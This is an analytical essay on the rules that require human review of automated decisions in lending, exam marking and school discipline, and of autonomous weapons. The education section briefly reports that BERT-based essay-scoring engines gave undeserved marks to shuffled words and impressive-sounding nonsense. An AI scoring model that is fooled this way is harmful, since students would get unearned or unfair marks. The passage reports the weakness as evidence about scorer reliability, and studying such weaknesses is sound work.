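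In the directive's preamble, the European Union justifies human intervention by the "high stakes" of credit scoring, which can determine access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, but adds that the lender need not grant credit after a review. This is consistent with a review meant to catch mistakes, since many refusals are correct, or with a hearing that has value whatever the outcome. On the second view, a bank that never reversed a refusal might still have done what the directive requires.

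Article 18 doesn't specify who should carry out the review, so the reviewer could be the same officer who refused the loan. The article also sets no deadline and doesn't list what the reviewer must read.

The directive goes further than the GDPR on competence. Article 33 requires lenders' staff to have appropriate, up-to-date knowledge of offering and granting credit, and of consumers' rights. Member states must set minimum requirements, and national authorities must supervise compliance and be able to demand evidence from lenders. But Article 33 doesn't mention automated systems, so an employee could meet its requirements without learning how her bank's model tends to go wrong. A member state could add this to its minimum requirements.

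The European Union gave member states until 20 November 2025 to adopt laws implementing the directive, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026. A directive works mainly through national law, so the review a borrower can demand and what her reviewer must know depend on what her country has enacted. The AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

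### American law: reasons first, then perhaps a person

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't require a human to take part in the decision. The OCC's 1997 guidance accepted a score as the sole basis for a credit decision if the bank regularly validated the model. An applicant can use the lender's reasons to correct a false entry or to apply elsewhere, but the Act gives her no right to present her case to a person.

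The Act's regulations treat human judgment as one type of decision system, with its own restrictions. They define a "judgmental" system as any that is not "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". A sound statistical model may use an applicant's age to predict repayment, as long as it doesn't treat people of 62 or over less favourably. A judgmental system may generally consider age only to assess something relevant in the individual case, such as the significance of a short employment history.

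Colorado's AI Act of 2024 promised human review on appeal, but the state replaced the act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) reports that this moved the start date from 30 June 2026 to 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it further.

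The replacement narrowed the Act but kept human review and defined it in detail. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a borrower can request "meaningful human review" after an adverse outcome, which can include much worse loan terms as well as a refusal. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must also

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
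- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the categories of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it.

This goes beyond California's definition of human involvement, which doesn't require training. The demand for primary evidence is also useful, because an officer is more likely to find an error by checking the payslips than by rereading the score report. As with the EU directive, a lender can't avoid the law by adding an officer to the original decision, because the law applies whenever the technology "materially influences" the outcome. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that Colorado, unlike California, gives consumers no right to opt out of the technology.

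However, Colorado's right to a human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a proper review costs $50 in staff time and the bank expects to earn $40 from the loan, the bank could argue that no review is reasonable. That argument would be strongest for small loans. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the right. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a borrower can't sue under this law over a careless review.

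The ban on defaulting to the output is also hard to enforce using a single file in which the officer agreed with the score. For three years, lenders must keep records that demonstrate compliance, but the law doesn't require them to record how often reviewers change decisions or test reviewers on cases where the score is known to be wrong.

### Experts who challenge the model

American bank regulators have set out more fully what they expect of the people who check the model itself, work they call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. It depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", so a competent expert would still fall short if her bonus depended on launching the model or if nobody read her reports.

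These experts never have to meet a borrower. If a model treats disputed medical bills as missed payments, a loan officer who notices can help the applicant whose file she is reading. An expert who finds the pattern in the data can get the model corrected for everyone, including people who would never have complained. But the expert is unlikely to notice that one applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, so a bank that wants to catch such errors also needs someone to review individual files.

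On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), effective challenge still requires appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies dropped the older text's details on separate reporting lines, pay practices and explicit authority to challenge developers. Those details had helped examiners check whether reviewers had influence.

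The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would also ask for information about banks' use of AI.

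The experts have an advantage over most human reviewers because they can eventually check their conclusions against events. The guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened, which for a credit score means checking which borrowers repaid.

### What overrides can show about loan officers

The same comparison can be used to test loan officers, and for almost 29 years the OCC expected banks to make it. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC told managers to sort overrides by type and measure how the loans performed. Policy overrides follow a special rule the bank has set for certain applications. Informational overrides are based on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling". The OCC wanted banks to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective. Banks with a cut-off band were also supposed to count the analyst's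 approvals inside it. Otherwise, the figures would have left out the cases where the analyst had the most influence.

The FDIC (2024), which insures bank deposits, likewise tells its examiners to expect managers to review reports on the performance of overrides.

A low-side override is an approval below the cut-off, and a bank can assess a group of them by waiting to see how many default. Suppose the model predicts a 4 per cent default rate for people just below the cut-off, and the officers approve 500 of them. If the officers choose no better than chance, about 20 of these loans should default. If only 10 do, the officers probably noticed something the model did not capture, because luck alone would produce 10 or fewer defaults only about one time in a hundred. A single officer is much harder to assess. With 50 approvals she should expect two defaults, but she would have one or none about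 40 per cent of the time by luck.

According to the OCC's guidance, a borrower's quality can take up to 18 to 24 months to become clear. The prediction of 4 per cent may also be unreliable, since the bank has lent to few people below its cut-off, and earlier officers may have picked those who looked unusually safe.

A refusal above the cut-off, or high-side override, leaves no such evidence, because someone who never receives a loan can't default on it. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-scoring company, suggests approving a small portion of these applicants when there are many of them, and tracking how they repay. If the bank chooses them at random and they repay as well as the model predicted, the officers have been turning away good customers, but if they default far more often, the officers were right to refuse. The bank will make some bad loans this way,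 but it can measure mistaken refusals that it couldn't otherwise detect.

The 1997 guidance did not require banks to publish their results, so it gave borrowers and legislators no way to learn whether officers' overrides were more accurate than the score. Even if published, one bank's results might not apply to another. An officer who knows about a customer's deposits can improve on a model that lacks this information, but may add nothing once the bank includes its account data in the model.

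In April 2026 the OCC rescinded the 1997 guidance, one of the few official texts instructing institutions to measure what their human decision-makers added. The new guidance on models has no comparable instructions for tracking officers' overrides. Banks can still track them, and have a commercial reason to. The change comes as Colorado and the EU are giving more borrowers a right to human review.

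### Discretion and discrimination

The OCC also monitored overrides because they can bring discrimination back into a decision. US law calls it disparate treatment when a lender treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The OCC reasoned that if a lender decides by score alone, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated", so different results are not disparate treatment. Human discretion makes disparate treatment possible because an employee may describe one applicant's finances more favourably when entering the data, help only one applicant to improve an application, or override the score for only one of two similar people.

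Two applicants might both score 195 when the cut-off is 200. The loan officer might phone the first, learn about a savings account and approve the loan, but refuse the second without calling. Each file may look reasonable by itself, and the officer may not have meant to discriminate. The OCC therefore told its examiners to compare groups, for example by checking whether refused applicants from a protected group were as well qualified as other applicants with similar scores who were approved through overrides.

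The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* extends the warning to second reviews, saying that subjective reviews may produce unlawful disparities if a lender lacks consistent guidelines explaining which judgmental factors count. The reviews that the EU directive and Colorado's law give borrowers could easily be subjective and lack such guidelines, and neither law's review provisions require lenders to compare results between groups. Borrowers also have to ask for these reviews, so people who are used to arguing with banks may gain the most, even if every reviewer is fair.

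Removing the officer would not guarantee fairness either. A model can disadvantage a protected group through a variable that looks neutral, and an attentive officer may be the first to notice. Detailed guidelines make officers more consistent, but guidelines that fixed the weight of every factor would amount to a second scoring model. A bank can keep some room for judgment by requiring officers to document a fact for each override, such as the savings account, rather than a general impression. FICO recommends recording a reason code for every override and avoiding vague codes such as "miscellaneous".

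### What the rules expect of the person

| Rule | Status | Contribution assumed | Competence required | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | In force | Judgment that doesn't simply follow the score | None in the article | Whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score |
| Consumer Credit Directive | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Judgment, and a hearing for the borrower | Knowledge of credit and consumer rights, with national minimums | Supervision of staff knowledge, but not of reviews |
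| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | None; no person required | None | None of a reviewer |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Judgment, with power to override | Training in the review and information about the system's limitations | None specified |
| Effective challenge | Guidance that banks may ignore | Judgment about the model | Expertise, with independence and influence | Comparison of the model's predictions with outcomes |
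| OCC guidance on overrides | Rescinded in April 2026 | Judgment, if the bank could show its value | Set by the bank | Performance of overridden loans, and comparisons between groups |

The rules on individual review mostly assume that the human adds judgment, and none makes the loan officer personally answerable for a wrongful refusal. The idea that the human adds moral standing fits the rules poorly, because under the directive a machine's refusal can stand unless the borrower objects. Her right to give the lender her point of view comes closest to that idea, since she might value being heard by a person even if the answer is still no. The directive doesn't state that the reviewer must have the power to reverse the refusal, although a right to a review would be of very little use without it.

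## Education: marking, admission and discipline

No later event shows what mark an essay deserved, whereas a bank eventually learns which of its borrowers repaid. An exam board can only compare one marker with another, so it is hard to establish whether a person marks better than a machine. Schools and universities also use software to help decide whom to admit and whom to punish, and a person reviewing those decisions usually has some facts to check.

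### Why an examiner has to be a person

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, oversees about 240 bodies that award some 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told them that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) said this was because its rules require human judgement in marking and because AI could make results unfair through bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how it awards marks.

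Improving the machine could resolve the second objection but not the first. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". A machine can't meet that definition, however accurate it is, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before allowing one to mark alone.

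The rule still doesn't require a person to read every answer. Ofqual doesn't count software as AI if experts set its marking rules and it can't adapt beyond them. Such a program might give one mark to everyone who writes "oxygen" and none to anyone else. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, explains that examiners exercise most of their judgement on such a question beforehand, when they decide which synonyms and misspellings to accept. With a long essay, they have to exercise much of it while reading the answer.

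Williamson argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, because that means deliberating about another person's thinking. This could be true even of a system that always gave the right mark, and it is less clear why a student should mind getting the right mark from a system that hadn't deliberated. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says that students put years of work into a course expecting trained people who understand the subject to mark their exams. But a student who enrolled knowing that a machine would mark her papers couldn't make that complaint. Bennett and Zhang, whom Williamson quotes, raise a more lasting objection when they ask what happens to students' writing if the students know that their reader can't understand it.

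Ofqual said in January 2026 that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", though it supported using AI to train examiners and check their work. The research behind that view is mixed. In studies from 2024 that Williamson reviews, GPT-4 matched expert markers on short answers, while GPT-4o, given no marked examples, was better at predicting an essay writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. Models have become much stronger since then, so these results are a poor guide to how accurately a current one would mark.

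Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026, but its position on marking seems not to have changed. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reports that the "regulatory approach remains the same". *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports a speech that summer in which Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said that AI makes mistakes and reflects biases when it marks, and that "we must remain in charge".

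*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital assessment, points out that human examiners also get tired and mark inconsistently. It describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time. But the kind of error matters as well as the amount. Paul Newton, cited by Williamson, observes that the public tolerates random marking errors better than bias, since random errors favour nobody in particular. Two tired examiners will probably make different mistakes, whereas a single model may mark down every student who writes in a certain style. The public could therefore find the model harder to accept even if it were more accurate than the examiners on average.

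### Checking the examiner and checking the machine

Ofqual bans AI as the *sole* marker but doesn't specify how much a person must do. Williamson describes arrangements in which examiners mark every script again, mark only some, or just monitor the statistics. She calls how much human involvement is needed for accountability "a key regulatory question" and doesn't answer it, although she reads the current rules as also excluding AI as the *primary* marker.

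*Using AI with confidence*, guidance from NCFE, another awarding body, requires assessors who use AI to review every submission in full, evaluate the AI's output critically and remain fully accountable for the mark. In principle this secures both judgment and accountability, but it gives up much of the time that AI was supposed to save. The mark sheet also looks the same whether an assessor reads the whole essay or reads five lines and accepts the suggested 14 out of 20.

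The AI's explanation of its mark may not help the assessor. Naismith and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, warn that GPT-4's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached a rating, and can make a rating based on a biasing feature of the text look justified. An assessor who only checks that the mark fits the explanation could therefore approve a biased mark.

Exam boards already have a way to test human examiners. When an examiner marks on screen, the board can add "seed" scripts to her queue. Senior examiners have already agreed marks for these scripts, and she can't tell them from the rest. If her marks differ too much from the agreed ones, the board can stop her marking and have someone else re-mark her work. Boards can also have a second examiner mark a sample of scripts. These checks matter because, as Williamson notes, a second marker in England is unlikely to see any given script.

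Ordinary seed scripts, for which senior examiners have already agreed a mark, wouldn't show whether an examiner can oversee a machine, because she might mark well alone but defer to the AI's mark when she can see it. To test that, the board would have to plant scripts with a wrong AI mark, say 6 where the senior examiners agreed on 11, and others with a correct AI mark to see whether she changes those too. Ofqual's 2024 policy doesn't require this. Williamson comes closer by recommending that monitoring cover how well the human and the AI work together.

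### Texas: an engine first, then a quarter to people

Texas lets software mark alone in most cases. Its state tests, known as STAAR, had a redesign that left them with six to seven times as many written answers, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The marking works as follows:

1. People score about 3,000 trial answers twice, and the state uses them to program a scoring engine to give the scores that people would have given.
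2. The engine scores every student's answer. It also estimates how likely its score is to match a person's.
3. At least 25 per cent of answers go to human scorers. They include answers on which the engine has low confidence and those it marks with a "condition code".
4. The state uses the human scores to monitor the engine throughout the marking period.

According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from a regional education service, an answer gets a condition code if, for example, it is blank or very short, is in another language, mostly repeats itself or the question's source text, or contains ideas that the engine doesn't recognise. A student with an original argument may therefore get a human reader if the engine flags the argument as unusual.

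The coded and low-confidence answers count towards the 25 per cent, so fewer answers are picked at random. If they made up 15 per cent of all answers and the state sent people only the minimum, the random check would cover another 10 per cent of all answers, drawn from the remaining 85 per cent. An answer that the engine had scored confidently but wrongly would then have about a 12 per cent chance of reaching a person.

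Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the state's own study, found that the scoring engine met the performance criteria for every question on a random sample of answers. The engine did poorly on answers it had scored with low confidence, which the agency took to mean that it was sending the right ones to people. That inference is reasonable, and Texas has at least compared the machine with people case by case. Most of the mandates in medicine and credit have no such comparison to support them.

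It compared agreement, which can mislead because some of it can occur by chance. If an engine and a scorer each marked a random 70 per cent of answers as zero, they would still agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two agreed on 79 per cent of these answers, kappa would be only 0.5, or (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58).

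Even high agreement with human scorers doesn't prove that the engine scores essays on the right features. Williamson cites research showing that people and machines can agree closely while relying on different features of a text. In another study, engines based on the language model BERT gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words and to impressive-sounding nonsense. Since the Texas engine learned from human scores, it could also have learned the scorers' prejudices, and the resulting scores would count as successes when compared with those of similar scorers.

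The Dallas school district asked people to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Judge Scott Brister was unpersuaded by the district's argument. He wrote that a rescore shows whether the scoring engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". His objection was reasonable, particularly if the district had chosen surprisingly low scores. A zero can only go up, so rescoring only zeros would raise the average even if the engine and the human scorers were equally erratic.

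In a fairer test, two people would each score the same random sample of answers without seeing the engine's scores, to check whether the engine's scores differ from theirs more than their scores differ from each other. Texas could do this, since two people already score every trial answer.

Human judgment went into building and monitoring the scoring engine, but no person has read most Texas students' answers. The Hays Free Press reports that a rescore is available for a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Like a borrower in Europe, a student has to suspect a mistake and ask for a human review.

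### Offering a place and watching an exam

The EU's AI Act classes four uses of AI in education as high-risk:

- deciding who is admitted to an institution, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers what they learn next;
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

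From December 2027 these uses will need overseers under Articles 14 and 26. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a university can't avoid this requirement by having someone approve each result without the power to change it, because the system would still count as high-risk. The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, even if a human oversees them.

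Admission raises a problem that marking doesn't. Suppose a university receives 20,000 applications, ranks them with software, and has staff carefully read the top 3,000. It can truthfully state that a person made every offer. But nobody has read the other 17,000 applications, and those applicants are the ones who might need a human to notice a mistake. After the *SCHUFA* ruling, they could argue that the ranking itself was an automated decision. To protect them, a rule would have to require human review of rejections, as the American health insurance laws do for refusals of care.

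In exam monitoring, the human reviewer's main job is to clear the innocent. Suppose software monitors 10,000 students at home, of whom 100 cheat. If it catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 90 cheats and 495 honest students. Even if a reviewer then watches each flagged recording, confirms nine in ten of the correct flags and clears four in five of the false ones, the university would accuse more honest students (99) than cheats (81).

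Ofqual told awarding bodies in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant", because human involvement was currently the best way to detect malpractice and make sure the work was the student's own. This still appears to be its position, according to *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, an article by RM, which sells monitoring software. Unlike the ban on AI-only marking, this position depends on what currently works best, so better software could change it.

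### An independent investigation before a suspension

A flag from monitoring software can also lead to a suspension or a call to the police. In 2026, Washington State considered a bill, SB 5956, on this issue. Its stated aims included stopping automated systems from replacing "the judgment of trained school personnel".

Under the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026), an automated system could not be the "sole or determinative basis" for a disciplinary decision. A principal who signs a suspension because of a risk score might escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions, like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the score would still be "determinative" if she would have decided differently without it. A family would have struggled to prove that, though.

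The bill also stated that a school could not suspend, expel or remove a student, or refer one to the police, based solely on surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". If software flagged a message that threatened to kill someone, staff would have had to find out, for instance, whether the students were discussing a video game. Such an investigation goes beyond reviewing the output because it involves looking for evidence that the software didn't have.

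But none of the bill's nine definitions explains "independent". It could mean that the investigator must gather her own evidence, or that she must not be the person who first acted on the alert. The bill referred to trained personnel but set no training requirement. It left human oversight to a model policy, due by February 2027, that schools "may adopt or adapt". The introduction described a prohibition on predictive risk scores for individual students, but the later text banned them only where an automated system was the sole or determinative basis. Schools could still have used software to work out a "level of concern" about a student to offer support.

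Supporters wanted a human involved for more than one reason. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026) summarises testimony that automated systems can contain racial and gender bias, which is an argument for human judgment. It also records the view that decisions affecting students' futures "must be made by people and not algorithms", which sounds like a claim about moral standing. However, the report notes that minority students already face disproportionate discipline. People made many of those decisions, which weakens the argument about bias.

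The Senate passed the bill by 35 votes to 13 on 10 February, but it did not become law. It went back to the Senate's rules committee on 12 March, according to LegiList's *SB 5956*, and BillTrack50's *WA SB5956* lists it as dead from that date.

### An instructor who must be a person

California's AB 2370, signed in July 2024, requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the minimum qualifications for the job. In *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes presents this as a guarantee that students will have qualified human teachers.

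An earlier version of California's community college rule would have barred AI from replacing faculty in "academic instruction to, and regular interaction with, students", and allowed it only as a peripheral tool, according to CalMatters. That wording would have protected a relationship between teacher and student, but the enacted rule covers only who holds the position. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* points out that the rule doesn't address AI for grading or tutoring. A college could apparently appoint a qualified instructor, have software tutor the students and mark their work, and still comply.

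The bill's history suggests that protecting jobs was a large part of its purpose. In the California Legislature's analysis, Cervantes says the bill is needed because AI could replace human workers "wholesale". She was more direct about a follow-up law, SB 241 of 2025. The California Assembly Higher Education Committee reports that it was meant to "protect all faculty jobs" in the community colleges. Another bill, SB 928, would extend the protection to California State University, including its librarians, counsellors and coaches.

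Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, and a legislature can legitimately choose to protect jobs. The law is also easy to enforce, since the only question is whether a college has a qualified person in the post. But a student can't rely on it to ensure that a teacher reads her essay.

### Where the reviewers will come from

| Rule or practice | Status | Contribution assumed | Competence required | Test |
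|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual on marking | In force | Judgment, perhaps moral standing | Training in the subject and mark scheme | Seeds and sampling for examiners; none required for checking AI |
| Texas scoring | State practice | Judgment, mostly about the engine | Training on example answers | Daily monitoring of human and engine scores |
| AI Act, four education uses | Oversight duties from December 2027 | Judgment and a veto | "Necessary competence", undefined | None specified |
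| Washington SB 5956 | Failed in March 2026 | Judgment, with moral standing in testimony | None set | None |
| California AB 2370 | In force | None of the four; mainly jobs | Minimum teaching qualifications | A check of qualifications |

The competence specified in these rules is mostly subject competence, and automation could make it scarcer. Many of England's examiners are teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that if AI replaced them in large numbers, fewer people would be able to tell when it was marking badly, and an exam board with results due in August would struggle to find substitutes if the system failed. She suggests teachers could keep their skills through professional development, but doubts schools would keep paying for it once the exams no longer depended on it.

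## Weapons: human judgment over the use of force

Unlike an exam mark or a loan decision, a strike can't be corrected afterwards, so a person can affect the outcome only before the weapon hits its target, sometimes with only seconds to spare. The main American policy requires weapons to allow human judgment, but it doesn't specify how much, or when someone must use it.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

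Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). This section describes the later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate".

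This rule doesn't require a person to approve each strike, as the directive's own categories show:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the attack.
- Other *autonomous* weapons select and attack targets, once activated, without any further human involvement.

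The directive permits weapons with three levels of operator involvement. The operator is in the loop with a semi-autonomous weapon and on the loop with a supervised autonomous one. With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, the operator may have no further role after activating it.

If an officer launches a missile at a particular column of tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous because she has selected a specific group of targets. If she instead sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, she has named only a class of target, and the missile selects which vehicles to hit. She may still have used judgment in the second case, by checking that no friendly tanks were nearby and limiting how long the missile could search. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's "human judgment" means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to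 use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. But an officer who has judged only the plan can't catch the mistake if the missile misidentifies a vehicle.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. A ship under attack from dozens of missiles may have no time for a person to approve each interception, and an interceptor that hits the wrong object over open sea will probably hurt nobody. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to infer from context whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

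Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and his main example is his own mistake. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The episode is weak evidence that human judgment prevents errors, since a trained leader made this one with good information by the standards of the time, but it is a much clearer example of accountability. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, as long as a person still made the decision.

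### Training, testing and senior review

The directive is more specific about preparing the operator than about what she must do. The weapon's controls and displays must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show her the system's status, and give her clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures so that the operators can exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review this training periodically to make sure operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

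This comes closer to oversight competence than most of the medical rules, because the training covers a particular system and how it can fail. But the directive doesn't set a pass mark. An operator could complete the course and still accept a false target when tired and under fire.

The testing rules mainly concern the weapon. It must work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a request for input could be a real query if the operator's answer can redirect the weapon as well as halt it.

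Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check that the design allows appropriate human judgment.
2. Before the military puts the weapon into use, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition check that the developers have *demonstrated* this. The demonstration has to cover the displays, procedures and training as well as the weapon's capabilities.

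Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". The defense secretary must give notice of such waivers under *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the U.S. Congress's annual defense act for fiscal 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted that as of 2019 no system was publicly known to have gone through the review.

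The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The human role then depends on soldiers following a procedure, which a commander could change without altering the weapon.

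### The revision ordered in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration set out to change the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) alleged in March that a Pentagon memo on AI from January had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The requirement seems to have remained in the directive, however, because later documents treat it as still in force. Human Rights Watch also described an attempt by one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, to secure a human role by contract. Anthropic said it had refused to let its models be part of weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

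On 5 June the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, to speed up military use of AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against any revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. Tan reports that the update was still pending on 24 July. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

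According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also makes commanders at every level "personally accountable" for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. The summary doesn't list preventing mistaken strikes among these obligations, although the law of war still applies to such strikes.

### The Senate committee's draft

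The executive branch can change a directive by itself, which is one reason some senators want the rules in a statute. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it content. Weapons would have to

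- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene in or end an attack, and a fail-safe for returning to manual control;
- give operators adequate data for monitoring;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The first two provisions guarantee the operator a veto, and the third gives her some basis for using it. The records would help an investigator learn why the system proposed a target, but they would show what the operator contributed only if they also covered what she saw, how long she had to decide and what she changed.

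The draft would write the existing senior review into law and require realistic testing against adaptive enemies. The office responsible for that testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses included strikes that an operator had stopped, the repository would be one of the few official records of people catching a weapon's errors. It still couldn't be used to calculate the share of errors people catch, because nobody would know how many had passed unnoticed.

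The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

For nuclear weapons, the draft sets a firmer limit. It prohibits the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", however accurate the system is. The rule could rest on the view that only a person has the moral standing to make such a decision, or on the fear that one machine error would be catastrophic. But it covers only who makes the decision. The draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on AI for the list of targets.

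The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives less detail and so leaves more to the department. In July the Arms Control Association called the Senate provisions' path through Congress uncertain, and they do not appear to have become law by early December.

Several senators had introduced their own bills before the committee met. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them and finds that nearly all require some form of human control, but none fully defines "meaningful human control". Most require training in the system's capabilities and limits, but don't describe what effective training involves or how it should deal with automation bias.

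### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the international debate, where campaigners have used it for more than a decade. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols. A group of government experts has been drafting "elements of an instrument" but has not decided whether the instrument would be binding.

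The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 uses a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines the campaigners' "control" with the American "judgment" and replaces "meaningful" with a standard that varies with the situation. This flexibility makes sense because defending a ship and attacking a city street call for different amounts of human involvement, but it also lets a state argue, weapon by weapon, that very little was appropriate. Human Rights Watch told the group that it cared less about the term than about banning systems that inherently lack such control. The draft doesn't explicitly ban them.

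The draft considers human judgment and control necessary to ensure that a weapon's use complies with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict. In particular, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and must take precautions. The draft lists measures that states "should" take, such as

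- having a person assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets;
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
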